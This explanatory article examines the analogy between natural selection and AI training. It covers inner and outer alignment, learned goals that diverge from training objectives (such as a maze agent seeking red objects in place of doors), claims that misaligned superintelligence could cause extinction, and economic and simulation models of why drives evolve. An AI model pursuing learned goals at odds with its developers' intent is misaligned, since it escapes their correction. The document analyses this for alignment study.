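# Natural selection as an analogy for AI training: what it shows about misalignment and why catastrophe does not follow from it

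## Natural selection, AI training and the programmer who wanted grandchildren

The evolution analogy is an argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It compares AI training with natural selection. Selection favoured inherited traits that left more descendants, yet the people it produced want food, company, status, music and much else, and hardly any of them care how many copies of their genes exist. Many writers take this as a warning that developers who train a system to score well on one measure may get a system that scores well but has other goals. Others find hope in the same history, and some think selection and AI training differ too much to support either conclusion.

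### The thought experiment

In a common form of the argument, natural selection is a programmer who makes living creatures, thinks of them as children, and wants as many grandchildren as possible. The programmer doesn't know how to design a mind, but can copy existing creatures with small random changes, release the copies into the world, and count their offspring. Only the designs that leave many descendants go into the next round. The programmer repeats this for millions of years without ever looking inside a creature to see what it wants.

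Early rounds of selection produce little more than reflexes. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a plain-language account of the argument by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of an insect that mates with anything that has a red dot on its back. Later rounds produce animals with drives, meaning that they want certain things for their own sake, such as sweetness or the safety of their young. These animals can work out for themselves how to satisfy their drives. Selection installed hunger in humans, and a human brain can work out that opening a refrigerator and eating a slice of Swiss cheese will satisfy it. As Alexander points out, no round of selection installed that particular habit.

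Humans appear very late. They love their children, but they also love their friends, play games, sing and want strangers to think well of them. Eventually they learn what the programmer was counting, but this changes almost nothing about what they want. They invent contraception and use it even though they know that sex raised their ancestors' count. Even people who want children seldom want to maximize the programmer's count. Alexander wants children, but he does not want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, as someone who cared about the count would.

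The programmer selected for grandchildren and got creatures that want many other things. The creatures can understand the programmer's wish perfectly well without sharing it, so stupidity does not explain the mismatch. The programmer would also have had little reason to worry beforehand. Before contraception existed, creatures who liked sex and doted on babies had plenty of grandchildren, and counting the grandchildren could not have distinguished them from creatures who wanted grandchildren as such. Sex was a proxy for grandchildren, because the two had gone together and the creatures pursued sex instead. The difference showed only when the environment no longer resembled the one in which the creatures had been selected.

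### Natural selection and fitness

The real process, natural selection, had no programmer. It requires only that things copy themselves and pass on their traits, that the copies vary, and that the variations affect how well their bearers survive or reproduce. *Simulating Evolution*, a textbook chapter from Runestone Academy, builds these three conditions into a computer model. Each organism is just a string of zeros and ones, and a function assigns every possible string a fitness. When the model runs, strings with high fitness become common.

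Fitness here means the expected number of descendants, or gene copies, that a type leaves. It is an expected number because luck plays a large part in any single life. A healthy, fertile rabbit may die in a flood before it breeds, but that doesn't make its type less fit. Biologists also use a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. A full sister has a one-in-two chance of sharing any given rare variant in a person's genes, so helping her raise one more child does half as much for that variant as having one more child oneself.

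Small differences in fitness can have large effects over many generations. If offspring in a large population copy their parent exactly, and type A leaves on average 1% more offspring than type B, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, or 1.01^t over t generations. If A begins as one individual in 10,000, it makes up half the population after about 930 generations, or roughly 23,000 years at 25 years per human generation. This can happen without any individual noticing the advantage or wanting it to spread.

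To say that selection "wanted" descendants is therefore a figure of speech. The economist Lionel Page freely describes evolution as a designer, but in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (2026) he warns against taking the designer literally, as a being with a goal, and also against calling evolution simply random. Mutation is random, but differences in survival and reproduction are not, and they give the process a direction. "Evolution did it" is short for a long series of events, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). One ancestor with a gene for liking sugar ate an apple and reproduced, then another did the same, and another, and after a few thousand generations everyone had the gene.

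### How developers train an AI system

A modern AI system is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Developers choose a training objective, a score that measures how well the network is doing, and let an algorithm adjust the weights to improve that score rather than setting them by hand.

The standard algorithm is gradient descent. In the usual formulation, which Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, teaches from scratch, the score is a "loss" that measures error, so lower is better. For each weight, the algorithm calculates the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone went up a little. It then moves every weight a small step downhill:

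new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

After many such steps on many batches of examples, the loss is much lower than at the start. The programmer in the thought experiment had to try random changes and wait for the results, whereas gradient descent calculates whether to raise or lower each weight.

Developers of language models apply this method in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each next word or word fragment. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word or fragment that followed, so a confident correct guess produces almost no loss and a confident wrong one produces a large loss. Pretraining yields a network that can continue almost any kind of text, whoever might have written it, but is not yet a dependable assistant.

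The second stage is reinforcement learning, often after a short phase in which the network imitates sample answers. The system answers a question, writes a program or carries out a task with many steps, and receives a numerical reward. The algorithm then changes the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Most comparisons with evolution are about this stage, because the system acts in an environment and training changes it according to a score of the results.

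### What corresponds to what

If a trained system ends up pursuing something, that is its learned goal, which is not guaranteed to match the training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and three colleagues, illustrates the gap with a system that learns to find its way through mazes. The system earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the system may go to the doors or, just as competently, to the red objects. The developers could not have told which from its training score.

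Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its designers intend. It can arise at two points, and the names now generally used for them come from Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the designers intend. For instance, a company that rewards answers users approve of will reward flattery as well as help. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a system whose learned goal matches the training objective, and the red doors are an example of inner alignment failing.

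The parallel with evolution, as its proponents draw it, runs as follows.

| | Natural selection | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Descendants (fitness) | Reward, or accurate prediction in pretraining |
| What the process alters | The genome | The network's weights |
| How it alters it | Random mutation, then differing reproduction | Gradient descent |
| What the product pursues | Drives: sweetness, sex, status, children's safety | Learned goals, if the system has any |
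| Where a mismatch shows | Contraception, cheap sugar | Situations absent from training |
| Who intended a result | Nobody | The developers |

Critics dispute the second row most. A genome builds a brain, which then learns opinions and habits over a lifetime, whereas gradient descent directly sets the weights of the finished network. Much of the debate is about how much of the argument still holds given that difference.

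The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Nobody intended anything by natural selection, so people who use contraception are only figuratively misaligned with anyone. Biology has a counterpart to the inner problem, a mismatch between what the process scored and what its products want, but not to the outer problem, because there was no intention that the score could misstate. Human evolution can therefore provide evidence about whether a system will come to want what its training rewards, but not about whether developers will reward the right things.

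### Where the idea comes from

Before Darwin, as Yudkowsky recounts in *An Alien God* (2007), the fit between a rabbit's legs and running seemed to prove that the rabbit had a maker. William Paley argued that living things imply a designer, just as a watch found lying on the ground implies a watchmaker. Darwin explained the fit without a maker, which raised a question Paley had no need to ask. If no one meant the rabbit to do anything, how do the rabbit's own goals relate to the process that shaped it?

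In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins compared genes to someone who writes a chess program. The programmer prepares the program as well as possible, but once the game starts, the program plays on its own. Genes likewise control bodies only indirectly, because they act too slowly to direct behaviour from moment to moment. Dawkins was explaining why animals need brains, not warning about machines, but his comparison already includes an absent designer and a creature that must act without further instructions.

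Evolutionary psychologists then made the point about motives explicit. In the 1980s, some researchers had looked for Darwinian influence on human behaviour by counting children, assuming that people act to have as many as they can. The anthropologist Donald Symons objected that selection explains how the mechanisms of the mind arose, but that those mechanisms need not raise anyone's fitness today. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides gave this view its best-known wording in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), which describes individual organisms as "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". They reasoned that selection cannot tailor an individual organism's behaviour to the situation it is in. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example that if taste buds worked to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start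 to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

Yudkowsky, who had helped to found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought this into the discussion of AI in several essays in November 2007. The most quoted is *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), in which evolution's single criterion breaks up into "a thousand shards of desire". The essay is mostly about people, and on the whole Yudkowsky is glad of the result. It also cautions that evolution "is not a human programmer", who could rewrite a whole design at once or simply type the goal in. Critics of the analogy would later press this point. Yudkowsky applied the idea to machines more plainly in the essays of 2008. In *Magical Categories*, he considered a proposal to teach an AI to value human happiness from examples of smiling faces, and objected that the same examples fit other goals, including one that a universe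 full of microscopic smiley faces would satisfy.

For a decade the comparison circulated mainly among people already worried about AI. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues put it in technical terms. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Most organisms, including plants, likewise follow rules of thumb that natural selection has already found. Human brains do search, and for things other than gene copies, so Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as one optimizer that produced another with a different objective. In a footnote, they call the example "an evocative analogy" and to some extent a proof that such a thing can happen, but say they do not expect it to withstand close scrutiny.

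Others have relied on the analogy more heavily. By 2024 it was familiar enough that a critical dialogue was titled *The Standard Analogy*. One of its two speakers complains about people who declare the alignment problem hopeless from an armchair, by analogy with a process that is not machine learning. The following year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the analogy near the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they deny that AI developers are engineers who design a machine for a purpose. They write that the developers' role is "that of natural selection", in that developers keep whatever produces the behaviour they want without knowing what is inside it.

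A different claim about evolution and AI often goes by the same name. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will act among AI systems themselves. If systems vary, pass on their traits to successors and spread at different rates, then the traits that help them spread will become common, whether or not those traits are good for people. This prediction is about competition between many systems, so it could turn out true or false whether or not training gives each system the goals its developers intended.

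The programmer's story raises two questions that writers on both sides tend to treat as one: whether training for X produces something that wants X, and how bad it is if it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares answer no to the first and expect a superintelligent system to cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing whatever it wants instead. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* grants that people eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, with no thought of their genes. But it draws the opposite conclusion about the second question, because human intelligence has been an enormous success when measured by reproduction. Although almost no one was trying to increase the population, there are now more than eight billion people, far more than there are of any other ape.

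## Why selection for descendants produces other drives

Economists usually describe people as maximizing something, and several have asked why it isn't offspring. The programmer in the thought experiment seems to have missed a simpler design, a creature that wanted only grandchildren. It would eat, court and make friends only when that gave it more grandchildren, and it would have no use for contraception. Creatures that like sweetness and sex for their own sake look like a clumsy substitute. Most of the economists' answers depend on how little a creature can find out in one lifetime.

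### What one creature cannot know

A creature that wanted only grandchildren would have to judge each action by its effect on them. A forager deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar root, for example, would have to estimate how it might affect her health, how her health would affect her chances of surviving and bearing children, and whether those children would grow up and find mates. Making this calculation for every action would be, in Page's words, "absurdly demanding", and probably beyond any nervous system. Storing a response for every situation would not work either, because there are far too many situations to list. Drives are a compromise between the two designs, in which the creature inherits its wants and has to work out how to satisfy them.

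It is easy to underestimate how much knowledge the calculation would need. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) note that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and that the figure varies with the partner's age, health and other visible features. A few mutations can make sexual desire stronger or weaker, but producing a brain that is born knowing the 2% figure, and how to adjust it for each partner, is vastly harder. Samuelson and Swinkels also compare grammar, whose basics fit into a couple of dozen pages, with nutrition, where a summary of present knowledge would run to thousands of pages and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do. Extra brainpower has drawbacks too, since human brains use a great deal of energy, babies' large heads make childbirth dangerous, and children take many years to mature.

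The forager would also struggle to learn from experience which foods lead to more descendants. Learning works best when results come soon and often, but grandchildren arrive decades after the meals in question. There are also too few of them to learn from, as the economist Arthur Robson pointed out in 2001. Suppose that one diet reduces lifetime offspring by 0.02 compared with another, and that people have two children on average, with the variation expected from chance. An observer who looked only at the number of children would need records of roughly 40,000 lives on each diet to tell the two apart with the usual 95% confidence. The forager has one life, but she can notice within the hour whether a food tasted sweet or made her sick. *Learning and evolution*, a paper on how the two processes interact, similarly observes that the senses in general give an individual only very indirect information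 about how well it is doing, and that evolution may be able to turn this information into internal signals of reward.

Selection can favour the better diet without such records, however complicated the causes are. If some people like carrots slightly more than others, and eating carrots helps them have more descendants, the taste for carrots spreads even if nobody has heard of vitamin A.

Selection also acts over periods longer than any individual's life. A forager who has seen only good harvests, and whose grandmother remembers nothing else, might sensibly conclude that famine is no longer a danger and leave the fattest meat on the bone. But famine may still come next year, and a strong liking for fat protects her from acting on that conclusion. The migration routes of game animals, by contrast, can shift within a few years, which is too fast for selection to follow but slow enough for a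 hunter to learn. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, describes a similar division of labour, in which a long evolutionary history has established that food is good and the individual knows where the food is. If the general fact takes the form of a desire and the local facts take the form of beliefs, the individual can make the best choice without knowing why food matters.

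Another reason is that selection works by small steps. A slightly stronger liking for meat can immediately benefit a creature that already eats, but a wish for many descendants helps only a creature that can also make long plans and knows which plans work. None of our ancestors had the concept of a gene copy, although an AI system may well have the concept of what its developers want. But the missing concept can't be the whole explanation, because people have always been able to see and count their grandchildren. For most of history, knowing how to have more of them would have been harder.

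### Sweetness in figures

Suppose a forager makes 100 food choices, and each wrong one reduces its number of offspring by 0.02. A forager that estimates how each food is likely to affect its number of offspring gets 60 right, and its 40 mistakes leave it with 0.8 fewer offspring. Another forager just likes sweetness. Sweet things in its surroundings are mostly ripe and nourishing, so it gets 95 right, and its 5 mistakes leave it with 0.1 fewer.

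That is a very large advantage. If either creature would leave 3 offspring by choosing perfectly, the reasoner leaves 2.2 on average and the sweetness-lover 2.9. If the two start in equal numbers and offspring copy their parent, sweetness-lovers outnumber reasoners by about 16 to 1 after ten generations.

If conditions change so that sweetness indicates the right food only 20 times in 100, the 80 mistakes leave the sweetness-lover with 1.6 fewer offspring. That is twice the reasoner's loss if the reasoner's judgement is no worse than before. Sweetness was a proxy for nourishment and is now a poor one, just as sex became a poorer proxy for grandchildren after contraception.

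Selection can favor a drive even if it sometimes does a lot of harm. On these figures, liking sweetness does less harm on average than reasoning does, as long as fewer than about 47% of lives occur in the changed environment. If the change never happened while the drive was evolving, selection could not have acted against the drive for the harm it does there.

The comparison also depends on how often the reasoner chooses correctly. If it made 96 right choices out of 100, it would lose only 0.08 offspring, and the taste for sweetness would be a handicap even in the old environment.

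### When a drive beats caring only about success

Samuelson and Swinkels worked out the general condition. In their model, a creature accepts or rejects an option, such as a meal. It succeeds, for example by living long enough to reproduce, with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. The creature never learns *p* or *q* directly. It gets an imperfect clue about each and uses one rule of thumb to turn the clues into estimates.

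Write Δ for the true difference, *p* − *q*, and δ for the creature's estimate of it. Success gives the creature a satisfaction of 1. Accepting may give it some satisfaction *y* as well, whatever happens afterwards. This *y* is the drive: a creature with *y* = 0 cares only about success, and a creature with a positive *y* likes eating for its own sake. The creature accepts the option when

*y* + δ > 0

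so a positive *y* leads it to accept some meals that it believes are slightly bad for it. The drive that gives the highest fitness satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0

The left side is the average true difference over the cases where the creature is exactly undecided. If accepting is better on average in those cases, a stronger drive would raise fitness, and if rejecting is better, a weaker drive would. At the best value of *y*, neither change raises fitness.

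By the same equation, selection favors no drive (*y* = 0) only if E[Δ | δ = 0] = 0, which means that when the creature judges two options equally good, they are equally good on average. A creature that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would meet this condition. Samuelson and Swinkels show that for such a creature, the goal "maximize the expected number of your descendants" does strictly better than any goal that also gives weight to eating or sex.

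One of their examples shows what happens otherwise. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the creature sees it exactly. Suppose also that *q* is always 1/3, but the creature's clue about it is noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A creature that takes both clues at face value will reject too many meals, because the noise makes going without food look safer than it is. When the creature is undecided, accepting is better by 1/6 on average, and the best drive is *y* = 1/3. The creature succeeds 50% of the time with no drive, about 52.5% with the best drive, and 55.6% with perfect knowledge of *q*, so the drive recovers a little under half of what the creature loses by not knowing *q*.

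A different rule of thumb could fix this case. But the creature meets situations with many values of *q*, and any one rule gets the undecided cases right for only one value. So in a varied world, some drive will almost always help. This argument assumes that selection can fit tastes to situations more finely than it can fit beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that no real creature uses a single rule for everything. They defend only the weaker claim, which seems hard to deny, that thinking is coarse compared with the variety of situations.

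The model also predicts that drives should be strongest where a creature's own estimates reveal the least. A drive corrects for what the creature would otherwise misjudge, so usefulness alone doesn't make a drive strong. If people like sex and can see that courtship leads to it, they need no separate liking for courtship, however important courtship is. Suppose the true difference rises in a straight line with the estimate, so that E[Δ | δ] = *a* + *b*δ with *a* and *b* both positive. The best drive is then *y* = *a*/*b*, which becomes very large as *b*, the amount that the creature's estimates reveal, approaches zero. For example, people can hold their eyes open for a few seconds, but soon the urge to blink becomes too strong to resist, and it is hard to imagine what reliable information would justify resisting it for longer.

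In the model, the creature never stops caring about success, and the drive is added to that concern. The theory therefore explains why people want food as well as offspring, but not why some people hardly care how many descendants they have. That explanation must come from the obstacles described earlier, since a wish for distant descendants adds little to fitness in a creature that could not have acted on it usefully.

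### Why satisfaction is relative and fades

People's satisfaction with a thing also depends on what else is available, what they had before and what their neighbours have. This may be another way of coping with limited knowledge, even though it looks like a defect.

Samuelson and Swinkels begin by explaining temptation with the example of a hunter, who usually has good information about whether a hunting trip is dangerous but poor information about whether food will stay plentiful enough to pass up the steak already on the fire. A hunter who took great pleasure in steak would go on trips that are too dangerous, and one who took little would leave cooked steaks uneaten. Moderate pleasure in eating steak, combined with discomfort at the sight of an uneaten one, avoids both mistakes, because the discomfort encourages eating what is there without encouraging the hunt. The discomfort also explains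 why people put a bowl of cashews back in the pantry before dinner. On this account, the inner conflict would have been useful even before people's environment changed, so it isn't merely a result of that change.

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offered an explanation of fading that builds on an idea Robson had also explored. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that has a highest and a lowest reading and can't register very small differences. For example, a creature might feel only ten levels of satisfaction, while a day's foraging can bring in anything from 0 to 1,000 calories. If the levels are evenly spaced, each covers 100 calories. In a season when every option yields between 400 and 500 calories, all the options feel the same, so the creature has no reason to look for the best one. If the ten levels shift to cover only that range,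 each covers 10 calories and the creature can choose well again.

The shift is bad for the creature, though not for its fitness. When conditions improve and a normal day brings in 800 calories, the scale has to move up, so 500 calories, which used to feel like a triumph, now feels like failure. A neighbour's success can also move the scale, because it is evidence of what the creature could have achieved under the same conditions. A drive of this kind steers the creature towards the better of its available options, but no fixed amount of food or status will satisfy the creature for long.

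A creature that foresaw all this might not bother to work for lasting improvements. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, suggest that selection could reduce the problem by separating the satisfaction that guides a choice from the satisfaction that follows it. This would fit psychologists' finding that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose, which would keep them striving.

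### The best reward for a limited learner

Economic models can show that a drive should help, but not how much it helps a creature that has to learn about its environment. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) measured this in small simulated worlds by separating two numbers that designers usually treat as one. Fitness is the researchers' score for a whole lifetime. Reward is what the simulated creature, or agent, receives from moment to moment and learns to increase. The researchers tested thousands of possible rewards, letting agents learn from each over a lifetime, and looked for the reward whose agents had the highest fitness.

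In one of their worlds, food and water lie in two corners of a grid of 36 squares, and the corners differ from one lifetime to the next. Fitness goes up by one for each time step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Among the 3,240 rewards tested, every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also made thirst unpleasant. But when a reward made thirst very unpleasant, agents spent their time drinking and ate too little. Under the best reward, a hungry agent received a penalty of 0.01 per step if it had drunk and 0.05 if it had not.

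A later paper with Jonathan Sorg, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, reported a larger effect. Singh, Lewis and colleagues placed an agent in a world of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps. The researchers compared three kinds of agent over 200 random sequences of worms.

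| What the agent gets reward for | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only, the same as fitness | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so that it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly novelty, with some reward for eating | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one that got no reward for anything. It planned carefully, but its model of the world couldn't represent that it had just emptied a corridor, so it kept expecting food where it had once found some, and got stuck. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the agent had not recently done in the same place. This drive, a kind of curiosity, kept the agent moving between corridors even though its beliefs about the worms were as inaccurate as before.

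In a third world the food is in boxes, and an agent must eat as soon as it opens a box or the prey escapes. In one version there is no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent does in the first half of its life can raise its fitness directly. The best of 54,000 rewards still made opening boxes more attractive than leaving them shut. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives playing with the boxes, and were ready when the food arrived. An incentive that wore off as the agent learned would not have worked, because the agent would have lost interest in boxes before the food arrived.

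Animal behavior fits this picture, since curiosity seems to be a drive in its own right. Singh and colleagues review older experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The animals' interest didn't fade when exploring stopped leading to food, as it should have if they had merely learned that exploring leads to food. Children also explore too soon after birth to have learned the connection.

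Part of the simulated result is true by definition. The search always included the reward that matched fitness, so the winning reward could not do worse than that one. The researchers also chose components for the rewards that they expected to help, including novelty, and they searched by computer instead of letting a population evolve. They could not have known in advance how large the gap would be, or that the best reward would give so little weight to the thing they were counting. They gave the agents each reward ready-made, so the experiments don't show whether an agent trained on a reward comes to want that reward.

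The economists' condition also appears in these worlds. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm and limited how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. When the agent could plan a little way ahead, curiosity helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. Once it could plan at least eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, no other reward did better than counting worms. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, for agents in general, the benefit of a separate reward disappears as their limitations do.

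They also compared the curious agent with one that could not see the worms either but kept track of the corridors it had checked. The curious agent ate about 0.075 worms per step and the other about 0.115, so curiosity made up for much, but not all, of the missing knowledge.

A drive shaped in one environment can still be useful in another. Sorg and colleagues tested an agent that could not sense its location inside a dark room, and found that the best reward made it dislike places where its predictions kept going wrong. They then used the same reward in a different world, where a giant fan blew the agent off course. The agent earned 0.078 worms per step there, almost as many as the 0.081 it earned with the best reward found for that world, and more than twice as many as with a reward for worms alone. In both worlds, the agent did better by avoiding places it could not predict. Whether a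 drive stays useful in a new environment depends on whether the change breaks the connection that made it useful, as it did when sweetness stopped going with nourishment.

### Letting selection write the goals

In 1991, before the experiments on rewards, David Ackley and Michael Littman ran a simulation in which nobody specified a fitness score or searched for a reward. Its creatures ate plants, hid in trees, fled from predators and reproduced if they had enough energy. Each creature had two small neural networks. One chose its movements and changed through learning. The other rated how good the creature's situation was. A creature inherited this second network from its parent, with mutations, and the network stayed the same throughout its life. After each step, learning made the last movement more likely if the rating had gone up and less likely if it had gone down. Selection therefore determined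 which situations the creatures rated highly, and each creature learned how to reach them.

Ackley and Littman reported that populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, but gave few statistics and no code. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt their simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each design, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps. Populations that did both lasted 1,075 steps on average. Those that only learned lasted 1,015, and those that only evolved lasted 837, slightly less than the 864 steps for creatures that wandered at random.

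These results support evolved goals less strongly than the original paper suggests. Learning made most of the difference, and evolution added about 6% to it. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules. Populations using these rules lasted 1,149 steps with learning alone and 1,277 with both learning and evolution, about 11% longer. Evolution helped both kinds of learner, but in this world the type of learner mattered at least as much as where its goals came from. Trials of 2,000 steps may also be too short for selection to have much effect.

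### Selection when everyone shares the same luck

These explanations for drives all start from some limitation of the creature, but a model from November 2026 gives a reason to doubt that even a perfectly informed creature would try to maximize its expected number of descendants. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers copies of an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only the copies that chose the task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only those that followed the rule do. All the copies in a generation face the same conditions, and none can tell beforehand what they will be.

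A single copy does better by choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy chooses the task, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment favours conduct, which happens after five generations on average. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. If successful copies leave two copies each, this lineage grows by about 21% per generation in the long run, whereas one that splits evenly between the two choices doesn't grow at all. Biologists call such a strategy bet-hedging, and it helps when a drought or a hard winter strikes a whole population at once.

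The result depends on how often the copies all face the same conditions. If each copy faced separate conditions, always choosing the task would be best for the lineage as well. If they all face the same conditions in half of the generations, choosing the task 88% of the time is best. The model also assumes that a wrong choice leaves no copies, which is harsher than most conditions in nature.

Selection here adjusts how often copies follow each objective in each kind of situation, rather than giving every copy fixed weights, such as three parts task to one part conduct. Brennan and colleagues show that an agent with fixed weights, if it gives any weight to the task, will choose the task more and more often as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where people never reward it for doing so. An agent that keeps count of what people have rewarded in each kind of situation eventually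 completes the task as often as they reward it, and not at all in situations where they never reward it. The researchers call this process socialization.

Later training can also undo socialization. If developers train the agent in a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, each round moves it back towards always choosing the task. The more experience with people the agent remembers, the more rounds it takes to reverse what it learned, so an agent with a limited memory reverts sooner.

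## How far people depart from maximising descendants

The programmer's story assumes that people do not try to leave as many descendants as they can. Demographers can test this with government birth records. The richest and healthiest populations in history have some of the smallest families, when they would presumably have the largest if people were trying to maximise descendants.

### Two centuries of falling births

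The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if today's birth rates at each age held throughout her life. The replacement level, the rate that keeps a population steady, is about 2.1 where few children die and slightly higher where child deaths are common. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Ritchie (2026), in *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level*, gives almost 5 for 1950. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, think humanity has probably now fallen below replacement, which never happened in any war or pandemic.

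Total fertility rates vary considerably between countries. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026), a bank's policy note, lists United Nations estimates for 2026 of 2.27 children per woman in Saudi Arabia and 1.93 in India. bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* puts Singapore's rate at 0.87 in 2025, down from 1.24 a decade earlier. These rates dip when women postpone having children, even if the women eventually have as many, so they can exaggerate a decline in family size, but postponement could not explain a drop from 5 to about 2.

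Women can have far more children than they typically do where birth control is common. *Understanding variation in human fertility* (Sear, Lawson and colleagues, 2016) shows that women in 70 populations with little deliberate birth control had 6.1 children on average, against 2.6 in 70 populations that practised it. In the early twentieth century, married women among the Hutterites, a North American religious community, averaged almost 11.

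Modern contraception made small families much easier to have, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because fertility began to fall too early. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates the start of the fall to the beginning of the nineteenth century in France, and to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The contraceptive pill arrived in 1960. Couples already knew about withdrawal, abstinence and abortion, and used them when they had reason to want fewer children. Most of Asia and Latin America followed between 1965 and 1985, when better methods were available.

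### Small families as a strategy

Having few children doesn't by itself show that people are failing to maximize descendants. A couple with five children who have one child each ends up with five grandchildren, while a couple with two children who have three each ends up with six. Small families might therefore be the best way to leave descendants, if parents with fewer children can give each child so much more that the child goes on to have a larger family.

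Biologists take this idea seriously because it works for some animals. The ornithologist David Lack proposed that the number of eggs birds lay roughly matches the number of chicks they can feed, and tested this by moving hatchlings between nests. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reviews the many experiments that followed, which had mixed results. For instance, kestrels given extra chicks raised more young but were less likely to survive to breed again.

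People who lived before modern medicine show traces of the same trade-off. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used Finnish church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to count women's children and grandchildren. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to a woman's fitness than the one before, but landowning families showed no such decline. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that in rural Ethiopia, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where sons inherited land, but not where the government had redistributed it. However, of the studies of births and surviving children that Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder review, only one found that the women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat smaller families.

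The defence also requires modern parents of two to have at least as many descendants as modern parents of five. In 1995, Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues used interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether some moderate number of children led to the most grandchildren. They found that the men with the most children had the most grandchildren. Children from larger families got less education and earned less, as the defence predicts, but they did not have correspondingly fewer children of their own.

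An inherited advantage in wealth might take more than two generations to turn into extra descendants. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find their descendants up to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children each person's parents had, so they could follow the effects of family size from the parents through to the great-grandchildren. Unlike the Albuquerque sample, which Goodman and colleagues call opportunistic, theirs included women and was close to the national average for fertility and infant mortality.

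The study measured social success by school marks, university entrance and family income, and biological success by survival to 16, marriage before 40 and number of children. For people born at the hospital, it also estimated long-term fitness by adding up the further children each living descendant could expect, weighted by relatedness. For example, a grandchild who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.25 × 1.6, or 0.4.

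Growing up in a small family brought social advantages but did not lead to more descendants. People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, and higher incomes too. Their children and grandchildren still had some of the advantage, and it was greatest in families that were already well off. But in later generations, people descended from small families were no more likely to survive or marry, and had no more children.

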